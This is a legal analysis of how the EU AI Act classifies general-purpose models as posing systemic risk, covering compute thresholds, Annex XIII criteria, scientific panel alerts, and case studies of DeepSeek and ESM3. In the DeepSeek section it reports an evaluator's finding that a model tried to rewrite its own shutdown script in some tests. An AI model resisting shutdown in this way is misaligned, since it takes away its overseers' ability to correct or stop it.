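ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court, in a non-binding opinion, to dismiss the appeal and keep the General Court's standard. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, places that standard between near-certainty and mere doubts, which ByteDance thought should be enough.

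If the same standard applied to AI models, a provider slightly above the threshold could probably meet it with poor results on a broad set of respected benchmarks. But differences between the two laws give each side an argument. A provider could point out that the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", so the Commission has borrowed a word that the legislature left out. The Commission could reply that a company that casts enough doubt on the presumption under the DMA may get a full market investigation, which is how Microsoft kept Bing and Edge, and Apple kept iMessage, out of the gatekeeper rules. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission either accepts or rejects the arguments. It may reject them if the provider could not "demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks, which seems to require more than casting doubt.

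The Guidelines are stricter than Article 52 in that they add the word "manifestly", but more lenient in that they require the provider only to call the presumption into question, not to disprove it. A provider cannot safely rely on this more lenient standard.

In the ByteDance judgment, the General Court held that a company cannot bring arguments or evidence to court that it did not use before the Commission. A court might well apply the same rule to Article 52. The provider would then have to prepare its case within the two weeks for notification and could add to it only at the later hearing, so a company that expects to cross the threshold should start testing well before it does. The right to be heard also gives limited protection. The Commission had not told ByteDance about one of its factual findings, but the General Court upheld the decision because the other grounds were enough.

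### When an accepted argument proves wrong

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission and argues that the model is well behind the frontier. The Commission accepts the argument, and the company releases it as an ordinary general-purpose model. A year later, university researchers publish a better elicitation method, which draws out more of a model's ability during testing. They give the model tools and more time to work on each problem, without changing its weights. The table gives invented average scores on one set of tests.

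| Model | Score with the original method | Score with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 52 | 78 |
| Best models when the Commission accepted the argument | 80 | 88 |
| Best models a year later | Not tested | 93 |

The European Commission's Guidelines state that an acceptance decision will require the provider to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are expected to, or if it emerges that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Article 52 contains no such rule, so the duty to notify again and any deadline for doing so would come from the decision itself.

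The company should notify the Commission again, although it could argue that nothing has changed because the weights are the same. The Commission accepted its case largely because the model scored 52, and the 26-point rise makes that score look like a serious underestimate. If the company had also told the Commission to expect little use of tools, the researchers' setup changes that fact as well. Information can be incorrect even if nobody lied. The company might reply that it gave the Commission everything available at the time, as the Guidelines ask. That reply is fairly good if the testing method is new, but poor if rivals were already using it.

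This does not mean the Commission should reverse its decision. The new score of 78 is close to the 80 that marked the frontier a year earlier, but the two scores come from different methods. Under the new method, the model is 10 points behind the old frontier and 15 behind the current one. The Guidelines do not specify which frontier counts after a second notification. The current one seems the natural choice, since the Commission would be deciding whether the model is among the most advanced now. On that comparison, the acceptance should probably stand. If the model had scored 92, the Commission would have good reason to reverse it.

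Suppose a second company has a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the same method raises its score from 52 to 92. On the Commission's reading, that company does not have to notify anyone, but the first company has to report a weaker result because its model once crossed the compute threshold.

After a second notification, the Commission may reverse its acceptance of the provider's arguments, and the model then "becomes" a model with systemic risk. The Guidelines do not make clear when the resulting duties start. The word "becomes" suggests that they start at the reversal, but after an ordinary rejection they apply from the moment the model met the test. Starting them at the reversal seems fairer if the company relied on the Commission's decision in good faith, but backdating them seems fairer if it obtained that decision with misleading information.

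The Commission can also leave its acceptance of the provider's argument in place and designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria. It might prefer this if the model is still some way behind the most advanced models but has millions of users, because the Commission can act on a model's impact even after accepting an argument about its capabilities.

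## How can the Commission designate a model itself?

Article 52 gives the Commission two ways to designate a model as posing systemic risk itself. *Designation for failure to notify*, under the last sentence of Article 52(1), applies to a model that already meets the test for systemic risk but that its provider has not reported. *Designation on the criteria*, under Article 52(4), applies to a model that the Commission finds, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, to have capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

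Both powers cover models that are already on the market. Article 52 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" without any condition about release, and two of the seven criteria are based on the number of users, most of whom a model gains after release. It is less clear whether the powers cover unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers still use only for research or prototyping.

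### What the Commission has to show

To designate a model for failure to notify, the Commission has to show that the model is general-purpose, that it presents systemic risks and that its provider did not notify the Commission. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can rely mostly on the presumption, and the dispute will be about how much compute was used. The Commission will usually need the provider's own records to settle this, since outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Below the threshold, the Commission has to prove that the model matches the most advanced ones. It may also have to explain why it is using this power against a provider that, on the Commission's own reading of the Act, had no duty to notify.

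In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately. In their view, the Commission would also have to show that the model's capabilities create a significant risk that can spread along the value chain. Otherwise a frontier model with near-perfect guardrails would be classified as posing systemic risk even if it could do no large-scale harm.

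Under Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk if it meets any one of the conditions, and Article 52(2) leaves it to the provider to show that a highly capable model does not pose such risk. Both provisions weigh against requiring the Commission to prove the risk itself. But a provider that never notified the Commission has had no chance to make its case, and Article 52(1) refers to models "presenting systemic risks". The Commission would be wise to hear the provider's arguments before deciding whether to designate the model.

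The Commission can designate a model on the criteria without finding a breach by the provider, which may have counted its compute correctly and reported everything it had to. The Commission needs to show only that the model's capabilities or impact are "equivalent", but that word is vague, and Annex XIII lists what to look at without specifying how much is enough.

Sometimes the Commission could use either power, for instance against an unreported model that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and has become very popular. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, designation for failure to notify is the harsher option, because it backdates the extra duties and exposes the provider to a fine. The Commission might still choose designation on the criteria if the model clearly matters but there is only weak evidence that its training crossed the threshold. Both powers are discretionary, so the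 Commission can also choose not to designate a model.

### The seven criteria

The table paraphrases Annex XIII from Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | When the facts are available |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | How many the model has | Before release |
| (b) Data | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Before release, though later training can add data |
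| (c) Compute | FLOP used in training, or other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy | Before release, though later training adds to the total |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Types such as text or images, the state of the art for each type, and specific kinds such as biological sequences | Mostly before release |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to | Partly before release, but new tools and tests can change the picture |
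| (f) Market reach | Whether the model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Only after release |
| (g) End users | The number of registered end users | Only after release |

The Commission must take all seven criteria in Annex XIII into account, but the Annex gives them no weights. Its only figure is the 10,000 registered business users in the EU at which a high market impact is presumed. Under Recital 111, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, the decision should rest on "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model could qualify even if it scores low on several. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

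Parameters, training data and compute are so closely related that once the Commission knows two of the figures, the third adds little. For example, the formula 6 × P × D gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters (P) and 15 trillion training tokens (D). Criterion (c) is more useful where a provider has published nothing, because the Commission can then estimate compute from cost, training time or energy use. It also lets the Commission consider compute below 10^25 FLOP, where no presumption applies.

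Criterion (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This suggests the Commission could compare a video generator with other video generators rather than with the best language models. Article 51 contains only one compute threshold for all types, so the Commission would have to work out the thresholds for each type itself.

Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences may matter mainly for broad models that can also work with such sequences, because the Annex applies only to general-purpose models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) take the mention as a sign that the legislators had biological dangers in mind, but conclude that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, currently falls outside the rules. ESM3 does not work with human language, so it does not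 meet the Guidelines' indicator for a general-purpose model.

After release, a model's assessment is most likely to change under criterion (e), which includes the tools a model "has access to". Customers and independent developers connect models to search engines, code editors and laboratory software, and build programs that keep them working on a task for hours. The Annex does not specify who must have supplied the tools. If tools added by customers count, a model could move closer to designation without any action by its provider.

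### What the 10,000-user presumption does

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model above has 14,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can then presume that the model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach, which satisfies criterion (f). The Commission still has to weigh the other six criteria and conclude that the model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities.

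The compute presumption is much stronger than the presumption based on 10,000 business users, because it covers the legal test itself and requires the provider to notify the Commission, which reaching 10,000 business users does not.

The threshold of 10,000 business users is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the Annex counts those to whom the model "has been made available". If a cloud platform with 40,000 business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue, the model arguably reaches the threshold that day, even if only three customers try it. The provider could reply that a business which has never used the model is not a "user" of it. A very popular open model, by contrast, might have few registered users, because anyone can download the weights without registering. The Annex does not specify whether customers of the companies that host an open model count.

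One of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Only the organisations that run a model's interface or API have good figures for this. Downloads and web searches are poor substitutes, and surveys fail because people know which chatbot they use but often not which model it runs on. Even API records can mislead, since one customer may run an app with many thousands of users.

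Röttger and colleagues propose that organisations serving more than a set number of users should report monthly user counts for each model. The regulator would add these counts together and treat a model's reach as relevant only if the total were high, perhaps millions of people. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

They also treat each dated version of a model as a separate model. The Commission has since introduced a lifecycle concept under which a provider's successive versions usually count as one model, so it would probably add their users together.

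### Is reach enough on its own?

A chatbot model of ordinary ability with 50 million users in the EU would be a borderline case for designation based on the criteria. Article 51(1)(b) seems to cover it, because the provision includes models with "capabilities *or an impact*" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. If the impact had to come from frontier capabilities, the words "or an impact" would add almost nothing, because a model with those capabilities already falls under point (a).

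Other parts of the Act support this reading. Recital 110 links systemic risk to both capabilities and reach. When a provider asks for reassessment under Article 52(5), the Commission considers whether the model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII", two of which concern reach. The Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which predates the Guidelines, attributes systemic risks to the most advanced models or to "other models that have an equivalent impact".

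The definition of systemic risk, however, suggests that a large user base is not enough for designation if a model lacks high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach is only one way for such a risk to have a significant impact on the market, so a large user base can increase the risk from these capabilities but cannot substitute for them.

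Much depends on what "specific" means, and Hacker and colleagues compare three readings:

- A category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must occur only in the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models pose them too.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models, even if weaker ones pose some of it.
- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker ones share it. Writing text would count.

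They would prefer the broad reading based on shared capabilities, but conclude that the Act as written supports the reading based on the level of risk. If they are right, the chatbot with 50 million users is probably outside the definition, because its most obvious risks, such as a political slant in its answers, are about as large in any other model with the same audience.

Hacker and colleagues think the Act is mistaken here, since weaker models can also do widespread harm. They favour the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places systemic-risk duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology. EU legislators had therefore already written a test based on reach alone, but they did not write one for AI models.

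Röttger and colleagues argue on practical grounds that reach should count. A widely used model, even one without frontier capabilities, can slowly shift what people believe through political or cultural bias or repeated errors. They expect this harm to be less severe than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, but think it is almost certainly happening already. They are careful about the law, however, and discuss models classified "in part (though not necessarily only)" because of reach. They also warn that a test based on reach alone would burden more providers and might draw attention away from the most serious dangers.

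A provider whose model was designated only for its reach could also argue that it has no systemic risks to assess. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act defines those risks by reference to high-impact capabilities, which the model may not have. Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show compliance. Röttger and colleagues found most of the commitments in a draft of the Code general enough to cover bias, but that flexibility does not settle what the Act itself requires.

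No court has decided how far the Commission can rely on a model's reach when designating it. The Commission could probably defend designating a model somewhat behind the frontier if the model's huge user base decided an otherwise close case. A decision based on reach alone would be much easier to challenge.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative, or *ex officio*, or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect either of the following:

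- point (a): the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- point (b): the model meets the conditions in Article 51.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts under point (a). This is odd, because a point (b) alert, which reports that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, seems like the natural start of a designation. The drafters may have reasoned that a model with high-impact capabilities is already in the class, so a point (b) alert makes the Commission "aware" of it and allows designation for failure to notify.

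That explanation does not work for a model that could qualify only on the Annex XIII criteria. Such a model does not meet the conditions in Article 51 until the Commission decides that it does, so on a literal reading the panel could never send an alert about it under point (b). Under the looser wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, the panel need only suspect that the model meets criteria that "would lead to" classification.

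The omission makes little practical difference, because the Commission can read an alert under point (b) and then open a case on its own initiative. It should still be careful how it describes the case. If it expressly cited an alert under point (b) as the basis for designating a model under the criteria, the provider could argue that Article 52(4) does not allow this. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts without excluding those under point (b).

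An alert must include at least a point of contact for the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons for concern, and anything else the panel thinks relevant, such as information it has gathered itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for adopting an alert. Panel members can start preparing one at any time. Adopting it requires a simple majority of all panel members, so an alert needs 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

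If the panel also wants documents from the provider, a third of its members (20 out of 60) must authorise the request. A rapporteur, the member leading the task, then sends it to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur for any of the panel's tasks under the Act but does not have to, so members who start an alert themselves cannot request documents unless the Commission appoints one. They also work unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

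Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. Before it does any of these, it must inform the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. If it does none of them, it must close the alert.

An alert therefore obliges the AI Office to respond, but not to designate the model. The Implementing Regulation does not list designation among the possible responses. But that regulation cannot take away a power that the Act grants, so the Commission could still designate the model, most likely after investigating it.

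Applications to join the scientific panel closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Members serve renewable 24-month terms and may not work for AI providers. They have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

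The panel's power to send alerts began a year after the Commission's power to designate, but the delay made little difference because the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no alert. It describes the panel as still planning its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control, though members had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

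### From evidence to decision

Article 52 covers how a designation begins and ends, but general EU law supplies most of the procedure in between. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration, which includes being heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, having access to their file, and receiving reasons for the decision.

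| Step | What the Commission does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Acts on its own initiative or after an alert | The Act, Article 52(4) |
| Evidence | Examines the model against the Annex XIII criteria, or against the test in Article 51(1)(a) if the provider failed to notify | The Act for the criteria and the test; general EU law for the duty to examine the case impartially |
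| Hearing | Shows the provider its case and its file, and considers the reply | General EU law, Charter Article 41 |
| Decision | Decides, with reasons | The Act for the power to decide; general EU law for the reasons |
| Notice | Informs the provider | General EU law; under the Guidelines, the duties after a designation on the criteria start at this point |
| Publication | Puts the model on a public list | The Act, Article 52(6) |

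The Guidelines explicitly provide for a draft decision and access to the file only when the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments against classification. But the provider also has a right to be heard when the Commission designates a model itself, because designation imposes new duties or confirms that the provider has been ignoring existing ones. The Commission will probably send a draft decision in that case too.

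The hearing matters more here than after a notification, because the provider may have had no earlier chance to argue its case. The provider may also have the best evidence. For example, if the Commission estimates 30,000 business users from a platform's customer list, the provider can produce records showing that only 2,000 of them ever used the model.

Article 52 sets no deadline for a designation, so the Commission may take as long as it reasonably needs. The article also does not require a vote by the member states.

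The public list covers all models with systemic risk, including those whose providers notified the Commission. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must keep the list up to date while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Act does not specify how soon a newly designated model must appear or how much detail its entry must contain. A company with a product built on the model may have no other official way to learn that the model's status has changed.

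## Which released models have been or could be designated?

The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026. The April 2026 version of its FAQ explains how designation works but names no designated model. Searches of official sites found no later decision and no copy of the public list that Article 52(6) requires. This is not conclusive, because the Commission could inform a provider of a designation well before it tells the public.

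The missing list is more surprising than the lack of designations, because it should also include models that providers themselves notified to the Commission. By Epoch AI's count, dozens of models had probably exceeded the compute threshold by mid-2025, and in the same FAQ the Commission tells providers of such models to notify it "without any further delay". Other basic facts can also be hard to get. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of certain models are available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

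Designation was also low on the Commission's agenda for the year. In February, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that sorted the Act's secondary legislation by urgency. It prioritised procedural rules for general-purpose models and de-prioritised the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. The Commission has since produced procedural rules for the proceedings that can lead to a fine, in a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, but has shown no public sign of returning to the criteria.

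The Commission can still designate models despite the delay, because Annex XIII is already in force and needs no further legislation. But for now nobody outside the Commission knows how it would weigh the annex's seven criteria. Two cases show how much depends on that weighing.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a version of V3 that DeepSeek trained further to reason through problems. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

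DeepSeek's technical report on V3 contains enough detail to estimate the training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters in the formula 6 × P × D gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues give post-training a share of about a fifth, and adding it brings R1's training compute to roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the true figure were twice as high, R1 would still be below 10^25 FLOP.

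LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports that by February 2025 Epoch AI had placed several models above the threshold, including OpenAI's o1 and Mistral AI's Large 2. The presumption therefore covered Large 2 but not DeepSeek's R1, even though R1 came close to o1 on reasoning tests and was well ahead of Large 2.

In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, from the spring of 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the compute threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time, with benchmarks to supplement it, and that the AI Office could also designate models based on their capabilities.

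These two developments call for opposite changes to the threshold. To include R1, the Commission would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also bring in every other general-purpose model trained with between that amount and 10^25 FLOP, even those with ordinary capabilities. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but leave R1 further below it. The Commission can avoid this trade-off by designating models individually. So far it has not changed the threshold, and it appears not to have designated R1.

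The table applies the Annex XIII criteria to V3 and R1, which the Commission would probably treat as one model.

| Criterion | V3 and R1 | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | Yes |
| (b) Data | 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training | Yes |
| (c) Compute | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Somewhat, at 40% of the threshold |
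| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text only | No |
| (e) Capabilities | Near the frontier in January 2025, far behind it now | Strongly then, weakly now |
| (f) Business users in the EU | No official count, and companies that download the weights need not register | Probably, if the Commission can establish the number |
| (g) Registered end users | No official EU count, though the app was very popular in 2025 | Probably |

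DeepSeek's R1 would have been a strong candidate for designation in early 2025. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, whether or not it met the compute threshold. Regnier's remark even suggests that R1 had high-impact capabilities and so counted as a systemic-risk model under Article 51(1)(a) without any Commission decision. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to comply with the safety and security duties unless it designates their model. That is more lenient than the Act's wording, but DeepSeek could reasonably rely on it, so in practice an efficient model below the threshold avoids the extra duties until the Commission designates it.

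The Commission could not designate any model until 2 August 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was already six months old. As of December 2026, the original V3 and R1 are far behind the most advanced models, and DeepSeek has released V4. The Commission would now have to base a designation of the original versions mainly on their reach, the ground most open to challenge. They still have users. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an Estonian company, Floxy, that cut its costs by about 92% by moving to V3. The transition rule for models released before August 2025 would further reduce the immediate effect of a designation.

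The Commission could take into account how V3 has changed since December 2024, because it treats DeepSeek's later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model. V4 is a new model if it had its own pre-training run. The Commission accepts in its FAQ that such questions may depend on technical details that providers do not publish, so outsiders may be unable to tell which model a designation would cover.

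Some of the official concern about DeepSeek has little to do with Annex XIII. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reports, citing an internal document, that the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports that European officials told the think tank that other companies might cut corners on safety to release similar small models quickly. Surveillance depends largely on who runs the service and where the data goes, and a race between companies is a problem of incentives. Neither would show that R1 matched the most advanced models. Misuse is more relevant, because a more capable model can give more help to someone who wants to do harm.

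A current DeepSeek model might be a better candidate than R1, but there is little public evidence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy on managing "systemic risk" that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, so a model may get one without the other. A company's use of the phrase "systemic risk" does not affect a model's status under EU law.

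About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, and in 12% with filters on. The higher figure matters more for designation, because people who download the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's filters and the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model. But the test measured what the model tends to do, whereas the Commission would need evidence of how capable and autonomous it is, or of its impact, to designate it.

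Huxiu also states that frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters owe all the systemic-risk duties. The Act has no such rule.

### The protein model ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. The three models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest freely, while the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

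DeepSeek's designation depends on whether the model is powerful or popular enough. ESM3 must first qualify as a general-purpose model, because the Commission can designate only those. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act does not settle whether it qualifies. Other software can clearly build on ESM3, as the definition requires, and Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. But the Act does not specify whether a model that performs many different tasks within one field, such as protein design, has "significant generality". Recital 99's examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

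The argument is harder to make under the Guidelines because ESM3 takes in and produces protein data, so it almost certainly fails the language part of their indicator. The Guidelines also list models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the class of general-purpose AI models.

Qureshi and colleagues say that ESM3 at least meets the compute part of the indicator easily. They report that EvolutionaryScale trained the 1.4-billion-parameter version with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens, about ten times the Guidelines' 10^23. That figure looks wrong for such a small model. The formula 6 × P × D gives the following:

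| Version | Estimate for one pass over 771 billion tokens | Passes needed to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | About 165 |
| 98 billion parameters | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | About 2.4 |

Developers do train models on the same data more than once, so 2.4 passes is plausible, but 165 is not. The published figure is probably for the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the largest ESM3 model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but the smallest would do so only after about 15 passes over the data. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest version, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the API's filters.

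They suggest that the Commission could revise the Guidelines by dropping the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform many tasks within a specialised field. On the corrected figure, dropping the language requirement would bring in the 98-billion-parameter version but probably not the open one. The Commission would still have to argue that the open version is an exception, general enough to qualify despite its low compute. The test for specialised fields would help only if it did not depend on the 10^23 FLOP indicator.

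They think the easiest short-term remedy is to designate ESM3 under the existing rules. The Commission would read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, then designate it under Article 51(1)(b). They would like the Commission to revise the Guidelines soon afterwards, but revising them first would be safer. Although the Guidelines do not bind providers, EU courts generally expect an institution to follow its own published guidance or give good reasons for departing from it. EvolutionaryScale could fairly object if the Commission designated a model that its own guidance seemed to exclude.

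If ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, some Annex XIII criteria would favour designation and others would weigh against it. The criterion on inputs and outputs would favour it, since it mentions biological sequences and considers the state of the art for each type. The criterion on capabilities might too, because ESM3 can do many protein tasks with little further training. Size and compute would weigh against designating the smallest version, which has few parameters and took little compute to train. User numbers would also weigh against designation, since a specialised research tool is unlikely to have nearly as many users as a chatbot. The Commission would also have to explain how a protein model can be "equivalent" to the most advanced general-purpose models, which are mostly language models. Comparing them directly on a benchmark would make little sense, so the Commission would probably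 have to compare how serious their possible harms are.

Experts disagree about those harms. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make some biological misuse easier, but they call this judgement subjective and have not tested it. They also cite researchers who think current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Their other two remedies would not require a model to be general-purpose. First, the EU could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria. This would settle the matter, but only after a long legislative process. It would also extend a law on general-purpose models to specialised ones, so legislators would probably want stricter criteria. Second, the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed European Biotech Act. Export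 controls could limit the spread of model weights across the EU's borders, but they would do little about misuse inside the EU.

### Should the Commission use the power?

The best argument for designating models is that the compute threshold increasingly fails to cover some of the models that matter. R1 was an early example. Distillation makes the problem worse because the computation used to train the parent model does not count toward the distilled model's total. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese AI models that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report makes a case for American policy and is hardly neutral. But if it is even partly right, some models owe much of their ability to computation that the Act does not count.

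The same report finds that near-frontier performance, low cost and ease of customisation are driving the adoption of Chinese open-weight models. Huxiu describes a similar shift in Europe, where Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product software. Article 51(1)(b) seems designed for cases like a model that is nearly as good as the best, widely used and trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also expects agents to matter, stating in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. Neither depends closely on training compute.

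Critics can reply that the criteria are too vague to use fairly. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's head of technology policy, insists that the Act is clear on when a model poses a systemic risk. The Act is clear about what the Commission may consider, but not about how much is enough to designate a model. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) adds that providers still partly define "frontier". This is a particular problem when the Commission has to show that a model is equivalent to the frontier, since the evidence may come from tests that the provider or its rivals chose.

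Vague criteria make it hard for developers to predict whether a model will be designated. A company planning a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can calculate its compute in advance, but it can't know how many businesses will use the model in a year or what tools customers will connect to it. Designation would affect an open-source developer more, because it would also end the developer's exemptions. The developer might respond by keeping its next model closed or by not offering it in the EU. However, when a model is designated on the criteria, the extra duties start only with the decision, so a developer that guessed wrong risks future costs but not a penalty for the mistake.

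The Commission also has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new enforcement powers at 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for AI safety, taken from a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Each designation requires evidence, a hearing and a decision that can survive in court, and it gives the AI Office another model to supervise.

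Limited staff justifies designating few models rather than none. Lowering the compute threshold would also catch efficient models, but it would create far more work, since the AI Office would have to deal with every provider with a model between the old and new thresholds. It could instead choose one widely used model with near-frontier capabilities and explain in its decision how it weighed each criterion. Other developers would learn more from that than from Annex XIII as it stands. Publishing the method first would be fairer to the provider concerned, so the decision to put off work on the criteria is hard to defend if the Commission means to use the power.

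Waiting also has a drawback. Unless the provider keeps improving the model, any case for designation based on its capabilities weakens while the Commission prepares it, as happened with the original R1.

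## From what date do the extra duties apply?

When the European Commission tells a company that its released model poses systemic risk, the company needs to know whether the extra duties begin that day or began long before. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the date depends on how the model came to be classified this way.

| What happens | When the extra duties start |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission and accepts the classification | When the model meets the test |
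| The provider notifies, but the Commission rejects its arguments against classification | When the model meets the test |
| The Commission designates the model for failure to notify | When the model meets the test |
| The Commission designates the model on the criteria | When the Commission informs the provider |

"The test" is the condition in Article 51(1)(a) that the model has high-impact capabilities. If a model crossed the compute threshold in December 2025 and its provider cannot rebut the presumption, the duties apply from that month, even if the Commission does not notice until 2029. Designation based on the criteria never imposes the duties retroactively.

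### Creating a status or recording it

The Commission regards designation for failure to notify as *declaratory*, meaning that it records a legal position that already existed, as when a tax office discovers undeclared income on which tax was already due. It regards designation on the criteria as *constitutive*, meaning that it creates a new legal position, as when a council lists an old house as protected and the owner's duties begin with the listing.

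Article 51(1), as published by the European Commission, supports this distinction. A model "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) depends only on a fact about the model. Point (b) requires a Commission decision, so no model can meet it before the Commission decides. Under point (b), the duties start when the provider is notified of the decision, because Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union says that a decision addressed to a particular person takes effect on notification.

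The wording of Article 52 is less clear. Under paragraph 1, the European Commission "may decide to designate" a model that it was not told about. This is odd if the model is already in the class, because it gives the Commission a choice and uses the same verb as paragraph 4, where designation does create the status. Under paragraph 3, after the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk, which could mean from then on. A provider could use both phrases to argue that its duties began only with the decision.

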